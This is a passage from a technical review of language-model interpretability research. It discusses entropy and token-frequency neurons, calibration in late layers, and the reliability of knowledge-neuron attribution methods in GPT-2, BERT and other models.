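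The next step was a singular value decomposition of the unembedding, $W_U = U \Sigma V^\top$, which finds perpendicular directions in the residual stream and orders them by how strongly the matrix amplifies them. A step of length 1 along direction $v_i$ moves the logits by a distance of $\sigma_i$, the $i$-th singular value. GPT-2 Small has 768 such directions, and the singular values drop sharply, almost to zero, near index 755. About a dozen directions therefore form an effective null space, where a component can write a great deal and barely move the logits.

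All six entropy neurons write almost exclusively into this space. Stolfo and colleagues measure this with the fraction

$$\rho = \frac{|V_0^\top w|}{|w|},$$

where the columns of $V_0$ are the last 12 directions. For a random vector, $\rho$ would be about $\sqrt{12/768} = 0.125$, so a value near 1 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

If these neurons barely move the logits directly, most of their effect should come from the change in the stream's length. To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the loss changed, in absolute terms, over 25,600 tokens of web text. They did so once with the normalisation recomputed, which gives the total effect (TE), and once with the normalisation scale held at its original value, which gives the direct effect (DE). The share of the effect that passes through the normalisation is then

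$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}}.$$

If ablating a neuron changes the loss by 0.010 on average, but by only 0.002 when the normalisation scale is fixed, then 80% of its effect passes through the normalisation. The total effect and the direct effect, which is measured with the scale fixed, differed substantially for the six entropy neurons but not for 100 random neurons from the same layer. In some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. The neurons with the highest $\rho$ also had the largest share of their effect passing through the normalisation.

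The experiment is evidence that these neurons do more than supply a constant bias. Replacing an activation with its average preserves any constant contribution, so the change in loss must come from how the activation varies from token to token.

Direct logit attribution, a standard tool, had missed entropy neurons because it holds the normalisation scale fixed. It multiplies a component's output by the unembedding and uses the product as the component's contribution to each token's logit. For an entropy neuron, this product is nearly the same for every token, so the neuron appears to do nothing. Almost all of the neuron's influence is in the scale term of the gradient, which disappears when the scale is held fixed.

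### Differences between models

Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that write mainly into the near-null space in every model they examined. The normalisation accounts for about 80% of these neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2 (a small Microsoft model), but only 30–40% in Pythia (a family of models built for research) and Google's first Gemma 2B.

One possible reason for the difference is dropout, which randomly sets some entries of the stream to zero during training and so encourages a model to store information redundantly. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in whether training used dropout. With dropout, the unembedding matrix had lower singular values, especially among the ten or so smallest, and so a more pronounced null space. They suggest that this favours the formation of entropy neurons, but this comparison did not include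 the neurons themselves.

Xu (2026) raises a more basic problem in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*. A direction that barely moves the logits can still change the prediction. In ten models, including seven Pythia models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, Xu took the part of the final residual stream that lies in the bottom 5% of the unembedding's singular directions, replaced it with its average, and compared the result with changes of the same length in random directions. Xu held the normalisation scale fixed, so the changes could not act through it, as entropy neurons usually do. As expected, the logits moved less than they did for random changes, but the output distribution and the loss changed several times as much on average.

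This is possible because the distance the logits move counts every token equally, and almost all tokens are implausible in any given context. After "She poured the milk into the", the prediction depends mainly on the difference between the logits of "cup" and "glass". Suppose each word has a probability of one half. Raising one of their logits by $\epsilon$ and lowering the other by $\epsilon$ moves the logits as far as doing the same to two absurd continuations, but only the first change affects the prediction. Xu found that the bottom directions hold a large share of the difference between the model's two leading candidates.

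LogitVar has the same limitation, because it too gives every token equal weight. A neuron could have a very low LogitVar and still favour "cup" over "glass", so that it promotes particular tokens as well as regulating confidence. This might explain some of the effect in Pythia that does not pass through the normalisation. Xu did not measure individual neurons, though, and his band of directions is several times wider than the one Stolfo and colleagues used. Most of the total excess change in loss also comes from the tenth of documents where it is largest. GPT-2 was not among his models, so his results are not direct evidence against the 80% figure there.

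### Models without normalisation

If entropy neurons act through the normalisation, they should stop working once it is removed. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* tests this on copies of GPT-2. The researchers replaced LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation with division by a fixed average, one normalisation step at a time, and briefly retrained the model after each replacement. In the finished model, lengthening the stream no longer shrinks the logits.

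In the copy of GPT-2 Medium without LayerNorm, the same entropy neurons still had long output vectors and low LogitVar, but ablating the top three had no measurable effect on entropy or loss. In the original model, ablating them lowers entropy by more than 3% and changes loss by only 0.1%.

The copy without LayerNorm was also overconfident. Its average entropy was 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original, and its expected calibration error rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (The paper prints the original's error as 0.0019, but with a confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020.) The disabled entropy neurons are probably only part of the cause. In GPT-2 Small, the researchers also retrained a control copy that kept its LayerNorm. Ablating the control's top three entropy neurons brought its entropy down to that of the copy without LayerNorm, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

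The results for GPT-2 XL, the largest model in the family, fit this pattern less well. Retraining with LayerNorm intact lowered the entropy from 2.396 to 2.358, while the copy without LayerNorm had an entropy of 2.381, so removing LayerNorm did not make the model more confident than retraining alone did. Ablating the top three entropy neurons in the original XL model also changed its confidence in the opposite direction from the smaller models. Selecting entropy neurons by their weights may have picked out the wrong neurons in XL.

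Normalisation also limits confidence by fixing the length of the stream, which caps the logits. The XL copy, which lacks normalisation, assigned such extreme logits after a few unusual characters absent from its retraining data that the loss on single tokens reached 5 million. Three sequences out of 10,000 raised its average loss on one dataset to 130, compared with 2.4 for the original model.

### Hedging

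Lowering confidence increases the loss when the model is right and reduces it when the model is wrong. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens and gives one a probability of 0.95. If an entropy neuron increases the norm of the residual stream by 25%, that probability falls to 0.913. The loss then rises by 0.04 if the favoured token is correct and falls by 0.55 if it is wrong. The model's original confidence implies that it is wrong on 5% of such predictions. The neuron reduces the average loss if the actual error rate is above about 7%.

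Stolfo and colleagues observed this trade-off in neuron 11.2378, in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. On ordinary web text, they clipped the neuron's activation, resetting it to its average whenever it rose above that. By comparing the loss before and after clipping, they found that the neuron slightly increases the loss on correct predictions but prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. In one example, the model wrongly assigns a high probability to "otherapy" after "Mes". The neuron activates at that point and makes the prediction less confident. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B shows the same pattern.

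To see when the model uses these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 Small on passages of 100 tokens, each written out twice. During the second copy, the model can predict each token by looking up what came next the first time, so both loss and entropy fall. The average activation of four of the six entropy neurons changed substantially. When they clipped neuron 11.2378 to its average from the first copy, entropy fell by up to a further 70%, so without this neuron the model would have been much more confident that the repetition would continue.

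Clipping two of the six neurons, 11.584 and 11.2123, slightly raised the entropy, so those two had been sharpening the distribution rather than flattening it. Another, 11.2870, was strongly active only for the first few tokens of a repetition. This makes sense because a short match may not continue. For example, a text that says "Mr. Smith" and later "Mr." again could follow it with a different name. In 1,000 natural passages that each contained a repeated six-token phrase, the pattern was similar but weaker, and clipping 11.2378 lowered the entropy by up to 20%.

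The model detects such repetitions with induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Stolfo and colleagues switched these heads off by forcing them to attend only to the first token of the text. Switching off a single head in layer 5 reduced the average activation of neuron 11.2378 from about 9 to about 4. Switching off two more brought the activation close to its level on the first copy. Switching off random heads from the same layers had little effect.

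They then replaced the output of the strongest induction head with its average over the second copies. This keeps the information that the text is repeating but removes the information about which token is being copied. The activation fell only from about 9 to about 8, so the neuron responds mostly to the repetition itself. For most of the entropy neurons, the signal from the induction heads seems to arrive indirectly, through other components in layers 8 to 11.

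Labeling neurons by the texts that activate them can therefore miss their effect on the output. The texts that most strongly activate neuron 11.2378 may well contain many repeated passages, so an automatic labeling method could reasonably label it a repetition detector, which would accurately describe only its input.

### Token frequency neurons

When a model is uncertain about the next token, a sensible fallback is to predict each token in proportion to its overall frequency. Stolfo and colleagues looked for neurons that move a model's output towards or away from these frequencies. They used Pythia 410M because its training text is public, which let them count the token frequencies $P_{\mathrm{freq}}$. They confirmed that the model's output tends to be closer to $P_{\mathrm{freq}}$ when the output's entropy is higher.

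They define a frequency direction in the space of logits by taking the log frequency of each token and subtracting the average, $v = \log P_{\mathrm{freq}} - \mathrm{mean}(\log P_{\mathrm{freq}})$. Adding a multiple of $v$ to the logits makes common tokens more likely and rare ones less so. To find out how much of a neuron's effect follows this pattern, they ablate the neuron, which changes the logits from $l$ to $l'$, and then restore the part of the change that lies along $v$:

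$$\tilde{l} = l' + \frac{(l - l')\cdot v}{|v|^2}\, v.$$

If restoring that part removes much of the neuron's effect on the loss, the neuron acts largely through token frequency. For five neurons in the last layer of Pythia 410M, restoring it shrank the effect substantially. In GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, about 60% of the effect of the strongest token frequency neurons came through the frequency direction, by this test. In Pythia 1B, these neurons changed the output's distance from the token frequencies about as much as entropy neurons did, but in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons had a much larger effect.

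One of these neurons, 23.417 in Pythia 410M, surprised Stolfo and colleagues. Raising its activation moves the output closer to the token frequencies by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. As a simplified example, suppose a common token makes up 90% of a text and a rare one the other 10%, and the model gives the common token a probability of 0.97. Lowering the common token's logit until its probability is 0.90 matches the frequencies and raises the entropy. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than their frequency warrants.

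Whether the effect raises or lowers confidence depends on what the model was going to predict. If it had instead given the rare token a probability of 0.90, the same change in logits would have raised that to 0.97 and lowered the entropy. This probably explains the result Stolfo and colleagues got when they repeated the study of duplicated text on Pythia 410M. Clipping neuron 23.417 raised the entropy there, so the neuron had been making the model more confident. On ordinary text it makes the model less confident, so it cannot be labelled as a neuron for either confidence or doubt.

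Token frequency neurons are also easier to mistake for meaningful components than entropy neurons. They change the logits directly, so their effect is visible under both direct logit attribution and frozen normalisation. Someone who looks at the tokens that such a neuron promotes most might see function words or rare fragments and describe the neuron as representing them. Some of the neurons that Katz and Belinkov noticed favoured function words and may have been token frequency neurons.

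Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, argue that these neurons are one visible part of a simpler structure. They looked for a direction $d$ in the residual stream that the unembedding maps to the log frequencies, $W_U d \approx \log P_{\mathrm{freq}}$ up to a constant, which takes a single linear regression on the weights. They found one that fits well in every family they examined (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia), in models ranging from 0.4 to 405 billion parameters. Splitting the normalised stream into $\lambda d$ and a perpendicular remainder then splits the prediction into two factors:

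$$p(t \mid \text{context}) \;\propto\; P_{\mathrm{freq}}(t)^{\lambda} \, L_{\mathrm{context}}(t).$$

At $\lambda = 1$ the token-frequency factor applies at full strength, and at $\lambda = 0$ it disappears. On 200 Wikipedia passages, $\lambda$ started high and fell as the context accumulated. It stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens, and jumped back up when they switched to a different article partway through, so it depends on the information in the context, not just its length. In Llama 3.1 70B, $\lambda$ eventually became negative, so the factor suppressed common tokens, similar to the surprising behaviour of one neuron in a much smaller model.

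This view, that any neuron, attention head or other component regulates the use of token frequencies exactly to the extent that it writes along $d$, seems slightly too strong. Stolfo and colleagues define the effect of frequency in logit space, while Liu and colleagues define it in the residual stream, and the unembedding does not preserve right angles between the two. Unless $d$ is one of the unembedding's singular directions, a component can be perpendicular to $d$ in the residual stream and still shift the logits in proportion to log frequency. The two definitions should often agree, but they can classify a component differently.

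### Limits of the evidence

Stolfo and colleagues studied only two types of component, both in the final layer, and note that models probably regulate confidence in other ways too. They also studied only next-token prediction on ordinary text, and leave open what these neurons do when a model answers questions or reasons through a problem. The largest model they studied has 7 billion parameters.

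The evidence from newer models is uneven. Liu and colleagues' results are the broadest, but they concern a direction in the weights and the model's overall use of it. They don't show how much any single neuron contributes. Researchers found entropy neurons in GPT-2 by searching for long output vectors. The same search could fail in newer models such as Llama 3 8B, where entropy neurons have comparatively short output vectors.

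It is also unclear how much entropy neurons matter in chat models, which are trained further after learning to predict text. This post-training is known to change a model's confidence. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compared base models with their post-trained versions, selecting ten entropy neurons from the last layer of each by output vector length and LogitVar. The selected neurons overlapped heavily, and the shared ones had similar values on both measures. The paper concludes that entropy neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. But it compared only the neurons' weights, and a neuron with an unchanged output vector may be much more or less active after post-training. Ruling out entropy neurons would require measuring their activations in both versions on the same prompts, and then ablating them.

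## How confidence is adjusted across the later layers

Stolfo and colleagues looked for entropy neurons and token frequency neurons only in the final layer, so their results don't show how much of the adjustment happens earlier or what else the late layers do. Both questions matter for the argument's second premise, that late calibration components have much of the influence over the output distribution. If the last few layers did little besides set confidence, almost any late neuron at the top of a ranking would be a confidence regulator.

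### Accuracy settles before calibration does

Joshi and colleagues followed accuracy and calibration layer by layer in four models. Their main test was MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, each with four options. After every layer, they took the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and decoded it as if that layer were the last:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(r^{(\ell)})\big).$$

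Researchers call this technique the logit lens. The probabilities of the option letters then give an accuracy and an ECE for each layer.

On the 4,705 humanities questions, Phi-2's accuracy stays near the 25% expected from guessing until layer 22, climbs until about layer 26, and then hardly changes. The ECE rises between layers 25 and 28 and falls between layers 28 and 31, the last. Joshi and colleagues call this fall a confidence correction phase. The other models, which also have 32 layers, follow a similar pattern on MMLU:

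| Model | Accuracy levels off | ECE rises | ECE falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (humanities) | layer 26 | 25–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama 2 7B | layer 27 | 25–27 | 28–31 |
| Mistral 7B | layer 24 | 24–28 | 28–31 |
| Llama 3 8B | layer 17 | 25–28 | 28–31 |

The fall in ECE is more informative than the rise, because a low ECE in the early layers can simply reflect guessing. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 and gets a quarter of the questions right has an ECE of zero. Once the decoded predictions start to favour one option, the ECE can rise.

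Accuracy can also stay steady while individual answers change, for example if a layer corrects five answers out of 100 and makes five correct ones wrong. Joshi and colleagues report each layer's accuracy but not how often the chosen option changes, so the late layers could still be revising some answers during the correction phase.

On four other datasets, which cover grammar, cause and effect, film reviews and common misconceptions, Phi-2's accuracy keeps rising until about layer 28, so the late layers do more than adjust confidence. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to separate a change in calibration from a change in the answers.

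### A calibration direction in Phi-2

Joshi and colleagues then looked for a direction in the residual stream that accounts for the correction. They took the change that each of the last three layers makes to the stream, scaled each change to length 1, and averaged them:

$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=29}^{31} \frac{r^{(i)} - r^{(i-1)}}{\left|r^{(i)} - r^{(i-1)}\right|}.$$

Adding a small multiple of $\hat{c}$ to the stream in Phi-2's upper layers lowered the ECE without harming accuracy. The changes appear in graphs, without numerical values. The direction came from humanities questions, but it also lowered the ECE on the other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, the dataset of common misconceptions. The same procedure gave inconsistent results in Mistral 7B and both Llama models.

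It is unclear what the direction represents. The average includes everything the last three layers tend to add, whether or not it affects calibration. An appendix instead describes the direction as the product of linear probes aligned with calibration error, which would be a more targeted method. Lengthening the stream could also explain the result, since almost any added vector that doesn't favour an option would make an overconfident model less confident. The paper doesn't report a comparison with random vectors of the same length. The TruthfulQA result is some evidence against this explanation, because the decoded probabilities there were often too low, so a vector that only reduced confidence should have made calibration worse.

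Joshi and colleagues also tested the near-null space, where entropy neurons write. They rebuilt the unembedding without its smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of singular values. Accuracy barely changed, and the ECE fluctuated slightly in both directions. They infer that the near-null space plays only a supporting role in calibration. But the test leaves the normalisation in place, so it would miss most of what entropy neurons do. The ECE could stay about the same even if entropy neurons did most of the confidence correction.

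### Whether the logit lens creates the pattern

Phi-2's output comes from the residual stream after layer 31, and training fits the final normalisation and the unembedding to that stream. They may therefore decode the stream from an earlier layer, such as layer 28, incorrectly. This could make the intermediate predictions look more confident than any the model would output.

Still, the logit lens decodes every layer in the same way, so the difference between layers 28 and 31 must come from what the last three layers add. Together, those additions improve calibration on MMLU, but the lens cannot show whether they depend on the question. If the layers added the same vector to the stream on every prompt, decoding at layer 28 would leave it out and could give an overconfident prediction, even though nothing had assessed how likely the answer was to be right. One could test this by replacing the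 output of each of the last three layers with its average over many prompts. If the ECE still fell between layers 28 and 31, the correction would be a fixed offset.

Layers that counteract each other could also distort intermediate readings. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that adjacent layers do this systematically in five of seven major open models. A reading taken between two such layers includes contributions that the next layer will cancel. This alone should make the ECE zigzag from layer to layer, but in Phi-2 it rises over several layers and then falls over several. The lens may exaggerate this rise and fall, but it probably doesn't create all of it.

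### Suppression of right answers in the final layer

An earlier study, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024), found that late layers reduce confidence in right answers. Its prompts, such as "As we all know, the capital of France is", combined 15 templates with 15 countries. In GPT-2 Small, whose layers are numbered 0 to 11, the decoded probability of the right capital overtakes that of the country's name at layer 10, then drops sharply in layer 11. Lv and colleagues point out that previous researchers had overlooked this drop because they tracked the answer's rank and not its probability.

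They attribute the drop to both the attention heads and the MLP in the layer. Most of the heads attend to the first token of the prompt. Some of these copy information from that position that promotes frequent tokens such as "the", "and" and the full stop, which lowers the probability of the right answer, although researchers often take attention to the first token as a sign that a head is inactive.

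The MLP then lowers the answer's probability further. To see how, Lv and colleagues approximated its output $m$ by a linear regression on the outputs $a_h$ of the layer's heads and the stream $r$ that enters the layer:

$$m \approx b + \sum_h w_h a_h + w_r r.$$

The intercept $b$ is a vector that the MLP adds on every prompt in the set. It was compared with an average token, defined as the mean of the unembedding's rows weighted by how often each token occurs in the training text. In GPT-2 Medium and Large, the projection of $b$ onto the plane containing the average token and the right answer had cosine similarities of 0.976 and 0.661 with the direction from the answer to the average. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random vector projected onto that plane would score at least as high about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2 Small, $b$ closely resembled the average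 token (0.933), but its projection had only a small similarity to the direction from answer to average.

Lv and colleagues interpret all this as a defence against overconfidence, since a confident wrong answer incurs a large loss in training. They call their explanation of the final MLP anecdotal because they could test it only in the GPT-2 family, as they lacked the training text needed to compute token frequencies for the other models.

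Their two countermeasures each target one half of the last layer. The first makes the layer's heads attend only to the final position. In GPT-2 Small, this raised the right answer's probability after the attention block from 13.41% to 31.68%. The second subtracts $b$ from the residual stream, which raised the final probability from 15.51% to 25.93%. The final probability in the unmodified model was 5.53%.

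These gains don't show that the original model was underconfident. All the prompts have a known right answer, and the test measures only that answer's probability, so it cannot detect the harm from extra confidence when the model is wrong. "The capital of France is" can also continue naturally with "not", "a" or "located", so a model trained to predict ordinary text should give these words some probability, even if it can reliably recall the capital.

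Both countermeasures also worked in OPT-1.3B, an open model from Meta. In Llama 2 7B, the last layer's MLP still suppressed the right answer, but the layer's attention heads supported it. The base version gave the right capital a probability of 29.11%, and the chat version gave it 76.60%. Lv and colleagues suggest that chat training weakens the suppression because people want an answer rather than a safe continuation, but they did not test this.

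### Sharpening by the late layers

Late layers can also make predictions more definite. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) studies 16 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and proposes that they work in four overlapping stages. In the last stage, called residual sharpening, the model removes features it no longer needs and narrows its prediction.

They classified neurons by how their output vectors affect the logits. Prediction neurons, which strongly promote a small group of tokens, appear about halfway through the models and are most common at around 85% of the depth. The suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues described outnumber them in the last few layers. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons.

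Lad and colleagues tested for sharpening by taking blocks of five consecutive layers and running each layer twice. Repeating layers from the second half of a model consistently lowered the entropy of its output. The repeated layers also contain attention heads and every other type of neuron, so this result does not show that suppression neurons cause the sharpening.

Suppression neurons carry information about specific tokens, though. In GPT-2 XL, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict from a single neuron's activation whether the next token would end in "-ing". The most predictive neurons were suppression neurons, and their probes did about as well as the model's own predictions.

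A late layer can sharpen the distribution while suppressing the right answer. Suppose the right answer is "Paris", and the probabilities of "Paris", "the" and "a" change from 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 to 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The entropy falls from 1.09 to 0.64, even though "Paris" has become less likely. The sharpening that Lad and colleagues found is therefore compatible with the lower confidence observed by Joshi and colleagues and by Lv and colleagues. Lad and colleagues measured the entropy of the whole distribution on general text, while the other two groups measured the probabilities of particular answers to questions.

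### Token frequency in a bias term

In GPT-2, some of the late adjustment comes from the final LayerNorm rather than from neurons or attention heads. After rescaling the stream, this LayerNorm adds a learned constant vector, called a bias. In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) removed this bias and compared the model's average prediction over 5,000 texts with the word frequencies in its training data. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

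| GPT-2 model | KL divergence with bias | KL divergence without bias |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The bias moves predictions towards common words. It is the same constant that favoured "John" over "Mary" in Nanda's example.

Removing the bias raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) from 19.4 to 65.9 in GPT-2 Small, but only from 11.4 to 12.1 in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 Large, halving the bias made generated text slightly more varied and left its quality about the same.

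The larger models match word frequencies almost as well without the bias, so most of their frequency information must come from elsewhere. Token frequency neurons could supply some of it. The Llama models must get all of it from other components, because RMSNorm has no such bias.

A gradient ranking of neurons and heads leaves the bias out, however much it affects the output.

### Leverage of layers and of components

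The second premise has some support at the level of whole layers. In GPT-2 Small, the last MLP alone lowers the probability of the correct capital from 13.41% to 5.53%. On MMLU, the expected calibration error (ECE) keeps falling over the last three layers, so the final layer is not solely responsible for calibration.

Gradient attribution ranks individual components, but a layer's total effect does not show how much each one contributes. The effect of GPT-2 Small's last MLP on the correct capital could come from a few high-ranking neurons or from hundreds of low-ranking ones among its 3,072. Neurons that produce the constant vector $b$ would also lose much of their score if the baseline came from a matched prompt.

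Late layers also contain many components that act on particular tokens. In the best-performing Phi models, suppression neurons alone make up a quarter of a layer, whereas Stolfo and colleagues selected only six entropy neurons for close study in GPT-2 Small. A few entropy neurons might still affect the output more than hundreds of suppression neurons, but none of these four studies compared the effects of the two types. The studies show that late calibration has a real effect on the output, but not that individual calibration components affect it enough to dominate an attribution ranking.

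## Knowledge neurons and the probability of the right answer

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai, Dong and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to find meaning with a gradient ranking. Dai, Dong and colleagues ranked a model's neurons by their effect on the probability of the right answer to a factual question. They called the top-ranked neurons knowledge neurons and argued that these neurons express the fact. Calibration components could also score highly, because the attribution target is a plain probability, without frozen normalisation.

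### How the search works

The model was BERT, released by Google in 2018, which predicts a missing word from the words on both sides. Each fact is a triple such as (Ireland, capital, Dublin). On average, about nine templates turn each triple into differently worded sentences that leave out the answer.

For each sentence, Dai and colleagues compute integrated gradients for the neurons at the position of the blank, with a baseline of zero. They keep the neurons that score above 20% of the highest score. Of these, they keep only the neurons that pass in at least about 70% of the sentences, adjusting this threshold until the facts of a relation have two to five neurons on average. Most of the remaining neurons are in the top few of BERT's 12 layers.

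The table compares these neurons with a control group that went through the same steps but with a neuron's activation as its score.

| | Gradient score | Activation only |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts with the same relation | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts with different relations | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Answer's probability when neurons are set to zero | −29.03% | −1.47% |
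| Answer's probability when activations are doubled | +31.17% | −1.27% |

The percentages are relative, so suppression would on average lower a probability of 0.50 to about 0.355.

The suppression result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experiment largely repeats the measurement used to select the neurons. An integrated gradient with a baseline of zero already estimates how far the answer's probability falls when a neuron is set to zero. The match is probably not exact, because Dai and colleagues needed only 13.3 seconds per fact, far too little time to integrate separately for each of 36,864 neurons. Doubling the activations is a more independent test, since it takes them beyond the range covered by the integration.

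Researchers still use the method. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) applies it to find neurons associated with knowledge about social bias and strengthens them to make a model less biased.

### What the paraphrase filter leaves in

Dai and colleagues introduced the filter because some high-scoring neurons might express syntactic or lexical information instead of the fact. It should work well against neurons that respond to particular wording, because a neuron that responds to the phrase "is a member of" will score highly only on templates that contain that phrase.

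But every paraphrase of a fact has the same answer. A neuron that promotes "Dublin" whenever that word is already probable can pass the test on all nine sentences, even if it has nothing to do with Ireland or capitals. A neuron that sharpens the distribution can also pass, provided that it is active on all nine and the right answer is the most likely word.

Such a neuron could easily produce a 29% fall. Suppose the right answer has a probability of 0.60 and a thousand other words share the rest equally. The answer's logit is 7.3 higher than each of theirs. If silencing a neuron makes the residual stream 10.6% longer, the gap shrinks to 6.6 and the answer's probability falls to 0.426, which is 29% lower. The answer is still the model's first choice, and the odds between the other words are unchanged.

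However, the table gives good reason to doubt that many of the BERT neurons are calibration components. A calibration component works on any topic, so it should appear for facts with different relations, but these facts share almost no neurons. Dai and colleagues also set to zero the output vectors of the 20 neurons that appeared most often for a relation. For four relations, including place of birth and occupation, this raised the perplexity of the right answers by 37% to 141%, compared with 1% to 10% for other relations. Removing neurons that sharpened every prediction would have raised perplexity more for the other relations.

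This evidence does not rule out token-promoting components. Two facts with the same relation share about one in four of their neurons but usually have different answers, so some of the neurons may promote a whole class of words, such as the names of capitals.

### Grammar

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same search to grammar. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". The target is the probability of the correct determiner.

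In BERT, the search found one neuron for singular determiners and another for plural ones. The plural neuron passed the filter for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. Setting it to zero lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and of words not used in the search, such as "both" and "several". Doing so also raised the probability of most singular determiners. A neuron that only regulated confidence would not separate singular from plural.

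The plural neuron also affects "scattered", which can describe a singular noun ("scattered rioting") but more often accompanies plural ones. Niu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar. The grammatical neurons lie in the same top layers as the factual ones and pass similar thresholds, so Niu and colleagues argue that both kinds hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

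They also argue that the neurons rarely control which answer the model gives. Suppressing them changed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect determiner. For facts, they cite earlier results in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer in 1.66% to 47.86% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

They also tested ROME, a different editing method that changes an MLP's weights. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". Another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for tooth pain. These failures show how narrow such edits can be, but they aren't evidence about what a gradient ranking finds, because ROME doesn't use one.

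If the argument from grammar is meant to show that the neurons hold no knowledge, it seems to me weaker than the case against the filter. A method that finds units for both facts and grammar may just be general. But the plural neuron shows that passing the filter isn't evidence that a neuron concerns a fact.

### Calibration neurons in the last layer of GPT-2

*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) reports a different result for GPT-2 Small. Balogh computed integrated gradients for the last layer's 3,072 neurons on 20 factual prompts and listed the top 20 neurons for each prompt. Eight neurons appeared in at least 16 of the 20 lists, for answers as unrelated as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Setting each prompt's top 20 to zero raised the right answer's probability by 8.0 percentage points on average, and lowered it more than slightly on only one prompt. Balogh concludes that the neurons route the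 prediction rather than store facts, with several of them pushing it towards words such as "the" and "and".

The 27 neurons that Balogh assigns to the routing system include at least four of the six entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied (11.584, 11.2123, 11.2378 and 11.2910), though he does not discuss entropy neurons. Neuron 11.2910 is also among the eight that recur across the prompts.

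Five of the routing neurons, two of them entropy neurons, supply 54% of the length of the layer's output on the tokens where the system is most active, yet zeroing all five raises perplexity by only 0.2% on average. Perplexity rises by 2.4% on text that is hard for the model to predict and falls by 0.4% on easy text. This pattern is also what one would expect if the neurons lower the model's confidence.

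The rise in the answer's probability is odd, because a large positive integrated gradient means that a neuron supports the answer, so removing the top neurons should have made the answer less likely. Balogh's lists probably include neurons with large negative scores, which Dai and colleagues would have discarded. He also ranked neurons separately for each prompt, which leaves out the paraphrase filter. His result is good evidence about which neurons have influence in this layer, but it is not a full replication of the original search.

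A result in an appendix by Niu and colleagues partly fills this gap. They did require neurons to recur across prompts, and kept only those with high positive scores. For masculine pronouns such as "himself", their search in GPT-2 found five neurons, three of which are among Balogh's eight: 11.1611, 11.2044 and the entropy neuron 11.2910. An entropy neuron can evidently pass this kind of filter. None of the three appears in the list for feminine pronouns, perhaps because "himself" is more common and neurons that favour common words raise its probability more.

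All this concerns one small model, and Balogh leaves open whether it applies to BERT.

### Editing as evidence

Dai and colleagues also tried to replace facts. They took a fact's knowledge neurons, left out those shared by many facts with the same relation, and changed each remaining neuron's output vector $w$ to

$$w - e_{\mathrm{old}} + 8\,e_{\mathrm{new}},$$

where $e_{\mathrm{old}}$ and $e_{\mathrm{new}}$ are the word embeddings of the old and new answers. The new answer became the model's first choice in 34.4% of cases. The same change to random neurons never succeeded.

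The edit makes a neuron strongly promote the new answer, whatever the neuron did before. It works as long as the neuron is active on the right prompts. Most random neurons are probably close to silent there, so they make a poor comparison. The neurons chosen by activation alone would be a better one, because they are strongly active but barely affect the original answer. If editing them worked equally well on the chosen fact, the edit's success would be little evidence of where the fact had been stored.

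Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the link between location and editing directly. They did not use gradient attribution. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model loses the answer, and then restores the original activations in a few layers to see how much of the answer's probability returns:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{restored}} - p_{\mathrm{noised}}}{p_{\mathrm{original}} - p_{\mathrm{noised}}}.$$

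In one example, noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" as the location of the Space Needle from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring some layers raised it to 0.5, the tracing effect would be 0.54.

"Does Localization Inform Editing?" compared the tracing effect at a layer with how well ROME could insert a false answer there, using 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, answered correctly. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, and close to zero at most other layers. When all layers were analyzed together, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

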